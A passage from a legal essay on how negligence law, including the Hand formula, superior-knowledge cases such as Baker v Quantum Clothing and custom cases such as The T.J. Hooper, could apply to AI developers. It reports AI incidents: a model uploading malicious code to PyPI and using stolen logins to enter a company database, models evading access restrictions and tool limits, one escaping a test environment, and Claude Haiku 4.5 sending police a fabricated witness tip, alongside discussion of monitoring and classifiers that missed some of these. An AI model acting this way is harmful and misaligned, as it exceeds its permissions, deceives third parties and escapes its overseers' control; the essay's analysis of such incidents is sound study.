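Developers also use AI to test a new model in many invented situations and grade what it does. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of test results for Mythos Preview, describes one such set of coding tests, in which testers wrote the start of the model's response to see whether it would go on to do something destructive. Mythos Preview did so in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for an earlier model. Anthropic's automated monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. The two results are hard to compare because the tests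 were designed to provoke bad behaviour. Even the lower rate could mean nearly 100 cases in a million responses.

The September analysis gives clearer evidence of what this testing can miss. In the most serious incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the code, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic says its pre-release testing had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

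Anthropic later built a simulation of the same exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The behaviour was easy to produce once somebody had thought of the right test, but Anthropic had not previously tried a security exercise that gave conflicting evidence about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The hospital patient has a simpler case, because testing a dosing program on patients with different medical conditions is an obvious step.

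Developers can also use their models to search the records of earlier tests. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some exercises that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

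No team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts in that time, so the model made a new precaution possible. It did not replace human investigation, and METR's agreement with Anthropic allows at least eight weeks for an independent inquiry. Even so, the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious incidents, some on websites run by US government agencies. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of their tools. One model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

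Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a form for sending the Philadelphia police tips about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website contained no description of the killer. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

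The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The notification had gone to spam and the police never investigated the tip. They still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

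Anthropic had some of the world's most capable models throughout those 72 days, but detecting this problem did not require one. Anyone reading the transcript would have seen a computer program claim to be a witness. The company seems to have lacked a process for promptly getting such transcripts to a competent reader, human or otherwise. Its huge search was for cases as serious as the break-ins, and a false tip in a spam folder was less serious. The new classifier for its tests might not have helped either, because it responds to unexpected internet access and this model was supposed to be online. Someone had to decide in advance to watch for models submitting forms to strangers.

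PHP's maintainers had known about the memory fault since 2024 but could not agree on what to do about it. A better detector would have helped them only by showing how dangerous the fault was, as the August reports eventually did.

If a false tip like this one had led to a wrongful arrest, the cost of building a detection system would not have been much of a defense for the developer. The developer could fairly ask the court to count that cost, because even with a capable model, staff would have to choose what to look for, connect the detector to every relevant log and respond to its alerts. But it had chosen to let a model act on random live websites, and it could have kept the model offline, as Anthropic later did, without any advanced AI.

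### What a court would need to know

In the hospital case, the court would first need to know how reliably the unreleased model finds errors in dosing programs. Its success with software vulnerabilities would be only indirect evidence. An expert who ran it on the old version of the program would already know where the flaw was. Calif's experience suggests that this knowledge could make a large difference, because the right question can lead a model to a flaw that earlier searches missed. A fairer test would use only instructions that a competent tester might have written before the injury. The expert should repeat the test several times, since a model may find a flaw in one run and miss it in the next. Planting other errors in the program and counting how many the model finds would also help.

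The court would then need to know the test's full cost, including the cost of checking false alarms. The earlier example assumed that the test would cost $20,000 and prevent $100,000 of expected harm. Suppose the $20,000 covers only the computing, and a pharmacist paid $100 an hour needs half an hour to check each alert. Under the Hand formula, omitting the test is still negligent with 500 alerts, when the total is $45,000, but not with 2,000 alerts, when it is $120,000. The number of false alarms could therefore decide the case, though the company might save money by having a model sort the alerts first, as PHP's security team does.

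Even a precaution that adds a small percentage to costs can be expensive when it applies to everything a developer does. For a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the older of Anthropic's two classifier systems would add $237 million a year and the newer one about $10 million. A court could reasonably reach different conclusions about the two systems, even if they blocked the same attacks.

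Finally, a detector's mistakes can hurt people. If the model wrongly flags a correct dose as too high and the company lowers it, patients will get too little medicine. The size of this risk depends on what happens after an alert. When a company tests a program before selling it, a pharmacist can spend half an hour checking a false alarm and reject it. But a classifier that blocks live users' requests does so before anyone can review its decision.

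## When a developer knows more than others

A developer that runs tests like these learns things about its products that outsiders cannot know. In American and English law, someone who knows more than most people about a danger may have to do more to prevent it. Judges have found this rule awkward to apply to companies, because a company that studies a danger can end up worse off than one that ignores it.

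### A lorry driver's special knowledge

Section 12 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts contains the American version of the superior-knowledge rule. If someone has "skills or knowledge that exceed those possessed by most others", a court considers them when deciding whether that person was reasonably careful.

In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015), the person with special skill was a lorry driver. Dale Cavallino, who had 31 years' experience, was driving a 65-foot lorry through a junction on a wet road when Ronald Dakter tried to turn left in front of him. They collided, and Dakter was seriously injured. A retired driving instructor testified that a lorry takes longer to stop when its trailer is empty, as Cavallino's was, and that lorry drivers should cut their speed by a third on wet roads, which Cavallino had not done.

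The trial judge told the jurors to compare Cavallino with a reasonable lorry driver with the knowledge of a commercial licence holder. They put 65% of the blame on him and 35% on Dakter, and assessed Dakter's damages at about $1.1 million. Cavallino appealed, arguing that the judge had held him to a higher standard than other road users. The court disagreed. It held that every driver had to take ordinary care, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances, and that Cavallino's training was one of the circumstances.

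The court used "standard of care" to mean the general test, which is the same for everybody. If the phrase means how much care a particular person has to take, the standard did rise, because a reasonable driver who knows that empty trailers stop slowly will slow down earlier. The difference matters mostly for jury instructions. A judge may tell jurors that a reasonable person uses any special knowledge he has, but not that the law holds him to a higher standard.

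The Wisconsin Supreme Court also distinguished the superior-knowledge rule from the related principle that anyone who practises a trade must use the knowledge and skill of a reasonable member of it. The superior-knowledge rule requires someone who knows more than a reasonable member to use the extra knowledge too. In the hospital case, a court following this approach would first compare the developer with reasonable makers of dosing software and then take into account anything else the developer knew. If the developer's staff had read a report about the kidney patients, the developer could not excuse itself by showing that other makers would have missed the flaw.

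Not every American judge accepts the rule for drivers. Chief Justice Roggensack thought the jury instruction was wrong, though harmless, because professional and amateur drivers share the same roads and should meet the same standard. Wyoming's highest court has refused to judge a lorry driver by his professional experience. *Personalizing Negligence Law* (Ben-Shahar and Porat, 2016) found that courts apply section 12 inconsistently. For example, one court took a hockey coach's experience into account, while another declined to consider a racing driver's skill. These disagreements probably won't help AI developers much, since training a frontier model is specialised work that nobody does as an amateur.

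### The English rule and the lone furrow

English judges still use a test from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), which the UK Supreme Court quoted in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). In *Stokes*, Mr Justice Swanwick held that an employer may follow a general practice that has long worked without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is clearly bad. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date. An employer that knows more than average about the risks may be "obliged to take more than the average or standard precautions". The employer still weighs the risk against the cost and likely effect of the precautions, so an employer that knows more is not automatically negligent for failing to take one.

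In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), a case about noise in shipyards, Mr Justice Mustill added that an employer is not liable for risks that its industry regards as inescapable at the time. But changes in social awareness, or improvements in knowledge and technology, may later turn them into risks that an employer should guard against. He dated that change in the shipyards to 1963, when the government published advice on noise and reasonably effective ear protection was already available. He thought courts should be "slow to blame" an employer "for not ploughing a lone furrow", including one that had failed to look for facts that weren't obvious.

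This could help either side in the hospital case. Undetected software flaws may once have been an inescapable risk, but the patient can argue that the unreleased model is an improvement in technology that changed this. The developer can reply that it would have been acting alone, because no other company could have tested its program this way.

### Hearing loss in the knitting factories

*Baker* concerned seven workers from knitting factories in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire who claimed for hearing loss. A 1972 government code of practice set a limit of 90 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day, but stated that this limit was not guaranteed to remove all risk, because some people are much more susceptible than others. The dispute was about noise of 85–90 decibels. The decibel scale is logarithmic, so noise at 90 decibels has about three times the energy of noise at 85.

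Mrs Baker had started work at 15 and spent 18 years in noise of about 85 decibels. She was the only one of the seven to prove that noise at these factories had damaged her hearing. The trial judge, Judge Inglis, would have awarded her £5,000 for slight hearing loss if he had found her employer liable.

He held that an average employer could rely on the code until the government consulted on new European rules in 1987–88, when employers should have realised that the old limit was no longer good enough. He allowed them two more years to introduce protection, so they were potentially liable from 1 January 1990. That was too late to help Mrs Baker, whose relevant exposure had ended in 1989.

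The judge set an earlier date for two of the four employers. Courtaulds, a large textile group, had a noise committee, and early in 1983 its lawyers and medical officer recommended ear protection for everyone exposed to 85–90 decibels. Courtaulds had also opposed a European limit of 85 decibels because of the cost, but had not denied that such noise was harmful. At Pretty Polly, a memorandum from December 1982 showed a 10% risk of hearing damage after 40 years at 85 decibels. The judge found that both companies understood the risk by the beginning of 1983 and, allowing the same two years to put protection in place, held them potentially liable from the start of 1985.

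Mrs Baker's employer, now Quantum Clothing, knew somewhat less. Its insurer had suggested ear protection above 87 decibels, and one manager knew of the European proposal, but the judge did not think this put it ahead of most employers. The fourth employer, Guy Warwick, had fewer than 400 workers, and there was no evidence that anyone there had heard of the 1972 code. Guy Warwick had five more years to act than the two companies that had looked into the problem. The judge admitted that it seemed unattractive for employers with safety departments to be worse off than those who "wallow in relative ignorance", but he thought this was inevitable if liability depended on what each employer understood.

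Cost played little part in the decision. The judge found that ear protection had never been expensive or difficult enough for a reasonable employer to refuse it on that ground. On a strict comparison of costs and harms, all four employers might have been negligent much earlier. But the official limit protected employers from liability if they had no reason to think it inadequate.

### Fresh knowledge and a more cautious opinion

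In paragraph 25 of the Supreme Court's judgment, Lord Mance objected to the earlier date. General knowledge about noise in the industry had hardly changed since the 1970s, and in his view Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had no important facts that other employers lacked. They had paid more attention to the published evidence and concluded that somebody should probably act on it. He said the trial judge had in effect blamed them "for ploughing a lone furrow but not doing so deeply enough". Lord Mance accepted that a company may have to do more if its extra resources or diligence lead to "relevant fresh knowledge", but he did not think a company should be liable sooner for taking a more cautious view of facts that everyone could know.

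Lord Dyson disagreed in paragraph 104. An average employer knew there was some risk below 90 decibels but could reasonably regard it as officially acceptable. Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had looked into the problem and realised that the limit was inadequate. Lord Dyson thought this was enough to make them liable, and that being unusually public-spirited would not have been a defence.

There was no majority for Lord Mance's view that the 1985 date should move later. Only three of the five judges, Lord Mance, Lord Dyson and Lord Saville, allowed the employers' appeal, and the result all three supported was to restore the trial judge's decision. According to the UK Supreme Court's official summary, the two dissenters, Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke, would have made the employers liable from the late 1970s. The two better-informed companies therefore remained in their special position, despite the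 arguments against it in the court's leading judgment. A later court would not have to follow Lord Mance's distinction but could find it persuasive.

Lord Dyson's position has some merit, because a company that has concluded that its factories are damaging people's hearing, and does nothing, seems more careless than one that has relied on official advice. But his approach discourages companies from investigating whether their factories cause harm. Lord Mance would have reduced that discouragement but not removed it. He thought Courtaulds should have needed less time to act because its surveys had already identified the noisy workshops, and would have given it until the end of 1988, a year less than the others.

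Lord Kerr would have dealt with the paradox differently. The code itself contained a warning that 90 decibels was not safe for everyone, and by 1976 an employer could have used published tables to estimate how many workers were at risk. He found it "remarkable" that an employer could escape liability because it did not ask the right question. His argument relies on constructive knowledge, which is what a party ought to have known whether or not it did. Every employer would be held to what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed, so none would benefit from ignorance. Lord Saville thought the dissenters were relying largely on hindsight.

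The judges also differed on how far a company can rely on an official code. Lord Dyson said following a code will often be a defence, but not if lobbying has weakened it or it has fallen behind the latest science and technology. A safety code for AI could fall behind much faster than one for factory noise.

### Private tests, user data and unreleased models

A developer's private test results are the clearest example of new knowledge. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company later concluded that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that it planned to limit the strongest of these capabilities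 to trusted testers at first. If OpenAI had released those capabilities to everyone and an attack had followed, it could hardly have defended itself by saying that other companies saw no danger in a model they could not test.

Some of a developer's beliefs are opinions rather than knowledge of this kind. In the same month, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Suppose two developers have read the same research and got similar test results, but only one concludes that the industry should slow down. Under Lord Mance's approach, a claimant could not hold the more worried company to a higher standard on the basis of that conclusion alone. Under Lord Dyson's, the company would be at risk of liability if it had decided that a precaution was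 necessary and then failed to take it.

Knowledge and caution are hard to separate when a test is inconclusive. OpenAI's August result was a new fact, but treating an unresolved danger as a reason for delay was a judgment about how cautious to be. A less cautious company might have released the model on the same evidence. Lord Mance's distinction would not settle whether that was negligent, so a court would still have to weigh the possible harm against the drawbacks of waiting.

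User data can also give a developer knowledge that nobody else has. Lord Mance thought the rising number of claims against Courtaulds in the early 1980s might have counted as special knowledge, but nobody had argued the case that way. If a dozen hospitals each reported one strange dose for a kidney patient, only the developer could see the pattern.

The *Stokes* rule on greater than average knowledge concerns what an employer actually knows, but a developer may store millions of conversations and test logs that no employee has read. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was in Anthropic's logs for 72 days before the company noticed it. If somebody had been hurt during that time, a claimant would probably have had to argue constructive knowledge, meaning that Anthropic ought to have found the tip sooner. That argument becomes stronger as models make the records easier to search, but it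 has to overcome Mr Justice Mustill's reluctance to blame a company for not looking where others don't.

Models that developers keep for their own use raise the hardest questions. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2, which Axios says staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company called it one of many exploratory versions and had no plans to release it. In November, citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies worried that the power of their models was growing faster than people's ability to control them. Many no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely.

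A record of a model getting out of a test environment gives the developer new knowledge about that model. It would matter if the model later escaped or harmed someone during internal use, even if the company had never sold it. An employee's belief that nobody should ever release the model is closer to the cautious opinions in *Baker*. The company may not share that belief, and Judge Inglis based his findings about Courtaulds and Pretty Polly on what their managers understood. In an American case, however, warnings that managers read and ignored could support a claim for punitive damages.

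An internal model can also reveal dangers in products already in use. If it finds a way around the safeguards on the developer's public chatbot, the developer knows about a weakness before its competitors or customers do. The developer may then have to fix the weakness or limit the chatbot, and the fact that the internal model was never for sale would not excuse a failure to do so.

The hospital patient's position is weaker, because nobody ran the unreleased model on the dosing program, so nobody at the company knew about the flaw. An American lawyer could point out that section 12 covers skills as well as knowledge and argue that the developer was unusually skilled at finding errors. The developer would reply that an idle model is equipment rather than a skill. Ben-Shahar and Porat note that a defendant's resources do not generally affect the standard of care in American law, except in medicine,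 where courts do not expect a small rural hospital to have all the equipment of a large one.

Under English law, the patient could draw some support from Lord Mance's remarks about resources. He saw no issue of special resources in *Baker* because the employers could not have learned more from any amount of research than they could already learn from the code. In the hospital case, the developer would very probably have learned exactly what it needed to know from a weekend of testing. But Lord Mance was discussing companies whose resources had produced knowledge, and he did not say that a company must use its resources to obtain it. Where a developer has left its model idle, an American claimant has a better argument under the Hand formula than under the superior-knowledge rule.

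English claimants would also have to prove that the developer owed them a duty. Nobody doubted that the knitting companies owed their workers a duty, so the court only had to decide how much care was enough. A developer's superior knowledge would not by itself overcome the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's doubts about whether developers of general-purpose AI owe such a duty.

### One standard or many

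Courts originally had practical reasons for judging everyone by one standard. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man who had caused a fire asked the court to allow for his limited intelligence. The judges refused because liability would then vary like "the length of the foot of each individual". The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes later added that nobody could measure each person's abilities precisely. Among economists of law, Richard Posner and Steven Shavell point to the cost of investigating every defendant, and Shavell and Warren Schwartz note that a uniform standard can discourage people from activities they cannot carry out safely at a reasonable cost.

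Ben-Shahar and Porat argue that better data weakens the practical objection and that courts should fit the standard of care much more closely to each defendant. They treat skill and riskiness separately. A skilled person can take precautions more easily, while a risky person causes more harm at any given level of care. If a driver is skilled but also unusually safe, the skill may be a reason for a higher standard and the safety a reason for a lower one. A more capable model often increases both an AI developer's skill and its riskiness, and both are then reasons for a higher standard.

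In their main example, an accident would cost $100. For each level of care, a skilled person pays half as much as the average person, and an unskilled person pays 50% more than average. The total expected cost in each case is the cost of care plus the remaining expected harm.

| Level of care | Chance of accident | Cost of care, skilled | Total, skilled | Cost of care, unskilled | Total, unskilled |
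|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 22% | $3 | $25 | $9 | $31 |
| Medium | 10% | $8 | $18 | $24 | $34 |
| High | 2% | $13 | $15 | $39 | $41 |

If the law has to set one level of care for both groups, and the groups are equal in size, medium care is best, with an average total of $26. If the law can treat them differently, it should require high care from the skilled and low care from the unskilled. This reduces the average to $23 because only the people who can provide safety cheaply have to take high care.

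The drawback of the tailored standard is that it gives people less reason to acquire the skill. Under that standard, an unskilled person pays $9 for care and a skilled person pays $13. Becoming skilled would lower the total cost to society by $16, from $31 to $15, but would leave that person $4 worse off even if the training were free. Under the uniform standard, the same person's cost of care would fall from $24 to $8, so they would gain the full $16. Ben-Shahar and Porat add that a company facing the tailored standard might prefer to hire less skilled staff for risky work.

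This is a more general form of the paradox in *Baker*, but the example exaggerates the problem under existing law. Section 12 can only raise the level of care required of someone, and courts generally make no allowance for adults with below-average knowledge or skill. Ben-Shahar and Porat discuss a similar hybrid rule, under which each person must meet the uniform standard or the tailored one, whichever is higher. In their example, an unskilled person would then have to take medium care, at a cost of $24, and a skilled person high care, at a cost of $13. Becoming skilled would still save $11, though this is a weaker incentive than under the uniform standard.

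The hybrid rule is also better for potential victims, who often cannot tell how skilled a stranger is. Under full tailoring, they would face a 22% chance of an accident from an unskilled person, compared with 10% under the hybrid rule. A hospital patient doesn't choose who wrote the dosing software, and would have good reason to object if a less competent company were allowed to do less testing.

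AI developers train more capable models mainly because they expect to profit from them, so a somewhat higher standard of care is unlikely to stop them. The incentive problem is more serious for skills used mainly to discover danger, such as those of a team that looks for harmful behaviour in unreleased models. Like Courtaulds' noise committee, such a team costs money and may produce the evidence that makes the company liable.

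Ben-Shahar and Porat suggest that courts could solve the problem by judging people according to the skill they ought to have acquired rather than the skill they have. A developer would then gain nothing by failing to hire a competent safety team. A court would need to work out how much skill was worth acquiring for that particular defendant, which may be hard for an individual driver. But a company that has hired enough experts to train a frontier model would struggle to persuade a court that it couldn't reasonably have hired people to test the model.

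## When a precaution is available to only one or a few firms

Any of the knitting companies in *Baker* could have bought ear protection for its workers, but the hospital patient's complaint concerns a model that only one company can use. This makes it hard for a court to compare that company with its competitors.

Courts usually want to compare a defendant's precautions with those of other firms in its industry. Custom, the usual practice in an industry, is evidence of reasonable care. If nobody in the industry takes a precaution, the defendant can argue that it is impractical or not worth its cost. If most companies take it, the claimant can argue that the defendant could have done the same. Neither argument is conclusive, because a whole industry may be careless or unusually cautious.

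### Radios on tugs

The leading American authority is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another opinion by Judge Hand. In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose were each towing three coal barges north from Virginia. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only shelter before New York. A gale struck the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank. The barges were in poor condition, but the owners of the barges and the coal also blamed the tugs for not taking shelter.

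The government broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day. Four other tugs with similar tows had taken shelter at the breakwater, and three of their masters testified that they had received the forecasts. The masters of the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose had their own radios on board, but neither radio worked properly. The master of the Montrose said he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecasts.

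In *The T.J. Hooper* (S.D.N.Y. 1931), the trial judge, Coxe, relied on testimony that 90% of tugs on the coast had radios. He concluded that carrying one was almost universal and that the tugs' owner should have supplied working sets. On appeal, Hand agreed about the result but not about the custom. He wrote that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, while the others left it to their crews. He held the owner liable anyway, because a radio was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and the only way to learn of some dangers. An industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", he said, and courts must in the end decide what care requires.

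Hand found no custom either way on radios, since some tugs had sets and others did not. He therefore did not need to decide whether a court could condemn a practice that everyone followed. He needed to say only that the owners who thought radios necessary were right and the others "too slack". *Catastrophic Liability* misdescribes the decision as overriding a common practice of going without radios.

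The decision helps the hospital patient because the developer could not avoid liability just by proving that no other company tested dosing software with such a capable model. But Hand was considering a device that any tug owner could buy and that other crews had used successfully. An unreleased model may have no record of successful use, and using it may itself be risky. If the model might escape its test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, the burden of the precaution includes that danger and the cost of containing the model.

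Hand also wrote in 1932 that a tug owner could "now" get a radio at small cost, although the barges had sunk four years earlier. That probably made no difference, because Coxe had found that radio was already well established in March 1928. In an AI case, a similar slip could decide the outcome, because a model that was secret when the patient was injured might be cheaply available to everyone by the time of the trial. Jurors would have to consider what the developer could have done with the model before the injury and what it knew then about the model's reliability.

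### An eye test for younger patients

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington went further than Hand had needed to. Barbara Helling had repeatedly seen her ophthalmologists about problems they attributed to her contact lenses. In 1968, when she was 32, they tested her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma, which had already destroyed most of her field of vision. One of the doctors thought she had probably had it for at least ten years.

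Experts for both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people that age had the disease. The court nevertheless held that the doctors were negligent and left the jury only damages to decide. The test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and it could have saved Helling's sight.

Courts usually let doctors' own practice set the standard of care. Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons—Malpractice—Court Disregard for the Standard of the Profession*, explains that judges do not expect lay jurors to know how to evaluate medical skills. Courts make exceptions if medical experts criticise the usual practice or if the carelessness is obvious to anyone, as when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. Justice Utter, who agreed with the result in *Helling*, found it illogical to call the doctors careless when they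 had taken all the precautions their profession prescribed. He thought the court was really imposing something close to strict liability.

Kelly and Manguno-Mire (2008), in *Helling v. Carey, Caveat Medicus*, object that the court weighed the cost of the test without help from experts. The test produces many false positives in people under 40. If it costs $10 and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, who each then need $100 of further tests, finding one case among 25,000 patients would cost $250,000 for the first tests and about $125,000 for the false alarms. That may be a reasonable price for saving someone's sight, but it is much more than the cost of testing Barbara Helling alone.

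Doctors and optometrists changed their practice. *Cost and quality implications of changes in tonometry use by optometrists* (1983) measured an increase in testing of younger patients at two institutions and found signs of the same change nationwide. According to Kelly and Manguno-Mire, research has consistently shown that the extra testing raised the cost of care without a matching reduction in disease.

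Washington's legislature tried to undo *Helling* in 1975. The original bill would have judged doctors by the skill and care that others in their profession "practiced", but the final version referred to the skill, care and learning that others "possessed". In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), a majority of the Washington Supreme Court held that this wording was consistent with *Helling*, since ophthalmologists possessed the skill to do the tests whether or not they usually did them. Two judges thought this reading defeated the legislature's purpose. Other states have not followed *Helling*, and even Washington treats it as exceptional.

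The hospital patient could still draw a useful comparison with Helling, where the doctors owned the instrument and used it routinely on patients over 40. If a developer uses an unreleased model to search its own code for security flaws but not to check its dosing program, the developer can hardly say that the model is unavailable or that it never trusts the results. But the developer can ask the court to consider every product that would need similar testing, not only the one that hurt the patient.

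### Safety frameworks as evidence of custom

Chinmayi Sharma, whom Ramakrishnan cites, has suggested holding AI developers to a professional standard of care, much like doctors. Under such a standard, the profession decides what was reasonable instead of a jury, as a reviewer for the legal scholarship site Jotwell explains. That would be a bad rule for precautions that depend on the most capable models. Only a handful of companies train such models, and if none of them adopted an expensive precaution, none would be negligent for omitting it.

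Under the ordinary standard, a claimant can use the companies' published safety policies as evidence of what is practical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies. All 12 described safeguards against misuse of released models, and 11 described measures to prevent model theft. Nine set thresholds at which a dangerous ability would call for stronger protection. Eight stated conditions for halting development, and seven said they would try to bring out a model's full abilities when testing it.

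A developer that released a powerful model with no safeguards against misuse would therefore find it hard to argue that such safeguards were unusual or impractical. The evidence is weaker on details. NVIDIA and Cohere focus more on risks in particular uses than on catastrophes, and xAI's policy describes procedures that the company "may" use. A policy also shows what a company has promised, which may differ from what its staff do. None of the nine elements METR compared is a promise to use a company's best model to check its other products, so these policies would not help the hospital patient much.

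*Catastrophic Liability* argues that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, already carry legal force because courts ask what practice is reasonable. But breaking a standard is not automatically negligent. The standard is evidence, and a jury may find it too lax or too strict. Kelly and Manguno-Mire report that in medical cases filed in court, lawyers used clinical guidelines more often to accuse doctors than to defend them. In one case, an appeals court allowed the jury to see two conflicting guidelines.

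Voluntary promises may also support a wider duty of care. Many developers have promised governments to guard against seriously harmful model behavior. Ramakrishnan thinks it plausible that these developers should no longer be able to deny responsibility for taking such care, because governments may have held back from regulating partly in reliance on the promises. He admits this stretches the usual legal principle, since an injured person would struggle to show that she relied on the promise herself.

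Developers can cite industry practice in their defence. In *Raine*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI pleads in its answer to the claim that its testing was state of the art. If this means that OpenAI tested as thoroughly as its competitors, it is an argument from custom, which a jury may reject. If it means that nobody could have tested better at the time, OpenAI's own unreleased models become relevant, because the family's lawyers can ask what those models could have found.

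### Liability for not using AI in English law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement addresses professionals who fail to use AI. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the panel would ask whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism should have used it. The answer depends on any guidance from professional bodies and on expert evidence about what competent professionals do. The panel thinks the question is "no different from that which arises in respect of any other tool".

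Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the panel's three examples. In the first, the radiologist could have obtained the tumour-finding system at a reasonable cost. In the second, an auditor fails to use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could practically review. In the third, a solicitor fails to advise a client to consider an AI tool for reading a large volume of documents. The panel adds that what counts as reasonable care changes over time, so professionals may have to use tools that were once rare or did not exist.

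Sir Geoffrey Vos, who chairs the Taskforce, similarly said in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* that doctors might be as liable for not using an available AI tool as for using it wrongly. But Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) argues that a claim against a professional for not using an AI tool may fail even if the tool outperformed human experts in tests, because the professional may not have known enough about it for that choice to be unreasonable. Ignorance is less of an excuse for a model's developer than for a doctor who buys the model.

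The panel's examples all concern tools that the professional could have obtained. If a court applied that approach to the hospital patient's case, experts could not say that competent makers of dosing software use the unreleased model, because only one maker has it. That probably favours the developer. The patient's best reply is that English courts do not accept every common practice. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that under the usual test for doctors, which still applies, a practice that responsible colleagues accept is normally good enough but must also withstand logical analysis. A developer's failure to use a cheap and reliable test might not withstand that analysis if it had no better reason than that its competitors lacked the test.

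### What competitors would have to do

Suppose the developer starts checking its dosing programs with its unreleased model and finds many errors. A smaller company sells a similar program and cannot use the model. American courts could not reasonably call the smaller company negligent for omitting a test it could not perform. They could still ask whether it should have used the best model on sale, paid the developer for access, or waited.

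The obvious precaution will often be to use a model that is already on sale, and Calif's discovery in PHP suggests how much one can find. Paying a competitor for access is harder to require, because the competitor can set the price. In the earlier example, testing the dosing program cost $20,000 and prevented $100,000 of expected harm. If there were no other way to find the errors, the developer could charge the smaller company $95,000, and the smaller company would be negligent under the Hand formula if it refused to pay.

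The price matters much less if there is a reasonable substitute. If a public model could prevent $80,000 of the expected harm, the unreleased model would prevent only $20,000 more, so the smaller company would not have to pay more than that for it. Competition between the leading developers therefore affects how much a rising standard of care would benefit them at the expense of smaller companies.

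Waiting for a better test is also a precaution, and its burden includes the good that the product would have done in the meantime. A company should not have to withhold a useful dosing program for months to prevent another $20,000 of expected harm. But if a model might contribute to a $200 billion catastrophe, and better testing would lower that probability by 0.1 percentage points, waiting for it would be worth up to $200 million.

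The wait may sometimes be short. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its vulnerability-finding model to only about 50 organisations, but by August Calif could make its discovery with a model on general sale. This is a single example from computer security, and a public model that is good at finding software flaws may still be poor at finding wrong doses.

A leading firm's practice could become a reasonable standard for other firms once they can get a comparable tool at a reasonable price and have had time to start using it. In *Baker*, the judge allowed employers two years to introduce ear protection. Two years would be far too long to allow for running a program through a model that a company can rent the same day, although setting up a good test and hiring people to check the results may take months.

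### Penalties for doing less than a comparable developer

A legislature could go beyond treating a competitor's practice as evidence and penalise a developer that omits a precaution a comparable developer used. Courts would then not have to estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, as the Hand formula requires, to find that the precaution was worth taking. The other developer's conduct would show that the precaution was practical and would be some evidence that it was worthwhile.

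Such a penalty would not help the hospital patient if no comparable developer had used its own best model to test dosing software. It would also give the leading companies a reason to avoid being the first to adopt an expensive precaution, or even to agree that none of them will adopt it. The Hand formula works better here because it can make a company liable even when all its competitors are equally careless.

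A penalty could also make companies spend too much on precautions. Suppose one developer adopts a $20 million precaution that prevents only $15 million of expected harm, perhaps because its managers are unusually worried or want to impress customers. If a comparable developer then has to do the same, it spends $5 million more than the precaution is worth. A better rule would treat the first developer's choice as strong evidence that the precaution is justified, but let the second developer show otherwise.

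A developer's duty to take a precaution would depend heavily on which other developers count as comparable. A precaution might cost $5 million for a company with its own powerful model and $40 million for a smaller company. If it prevents $15 million of expected harm in each case, the Hand formula requires it only of the first company. A penalty that ignored this difference in cost might drive the smaller company out of the market and leave the larger one with its customers.

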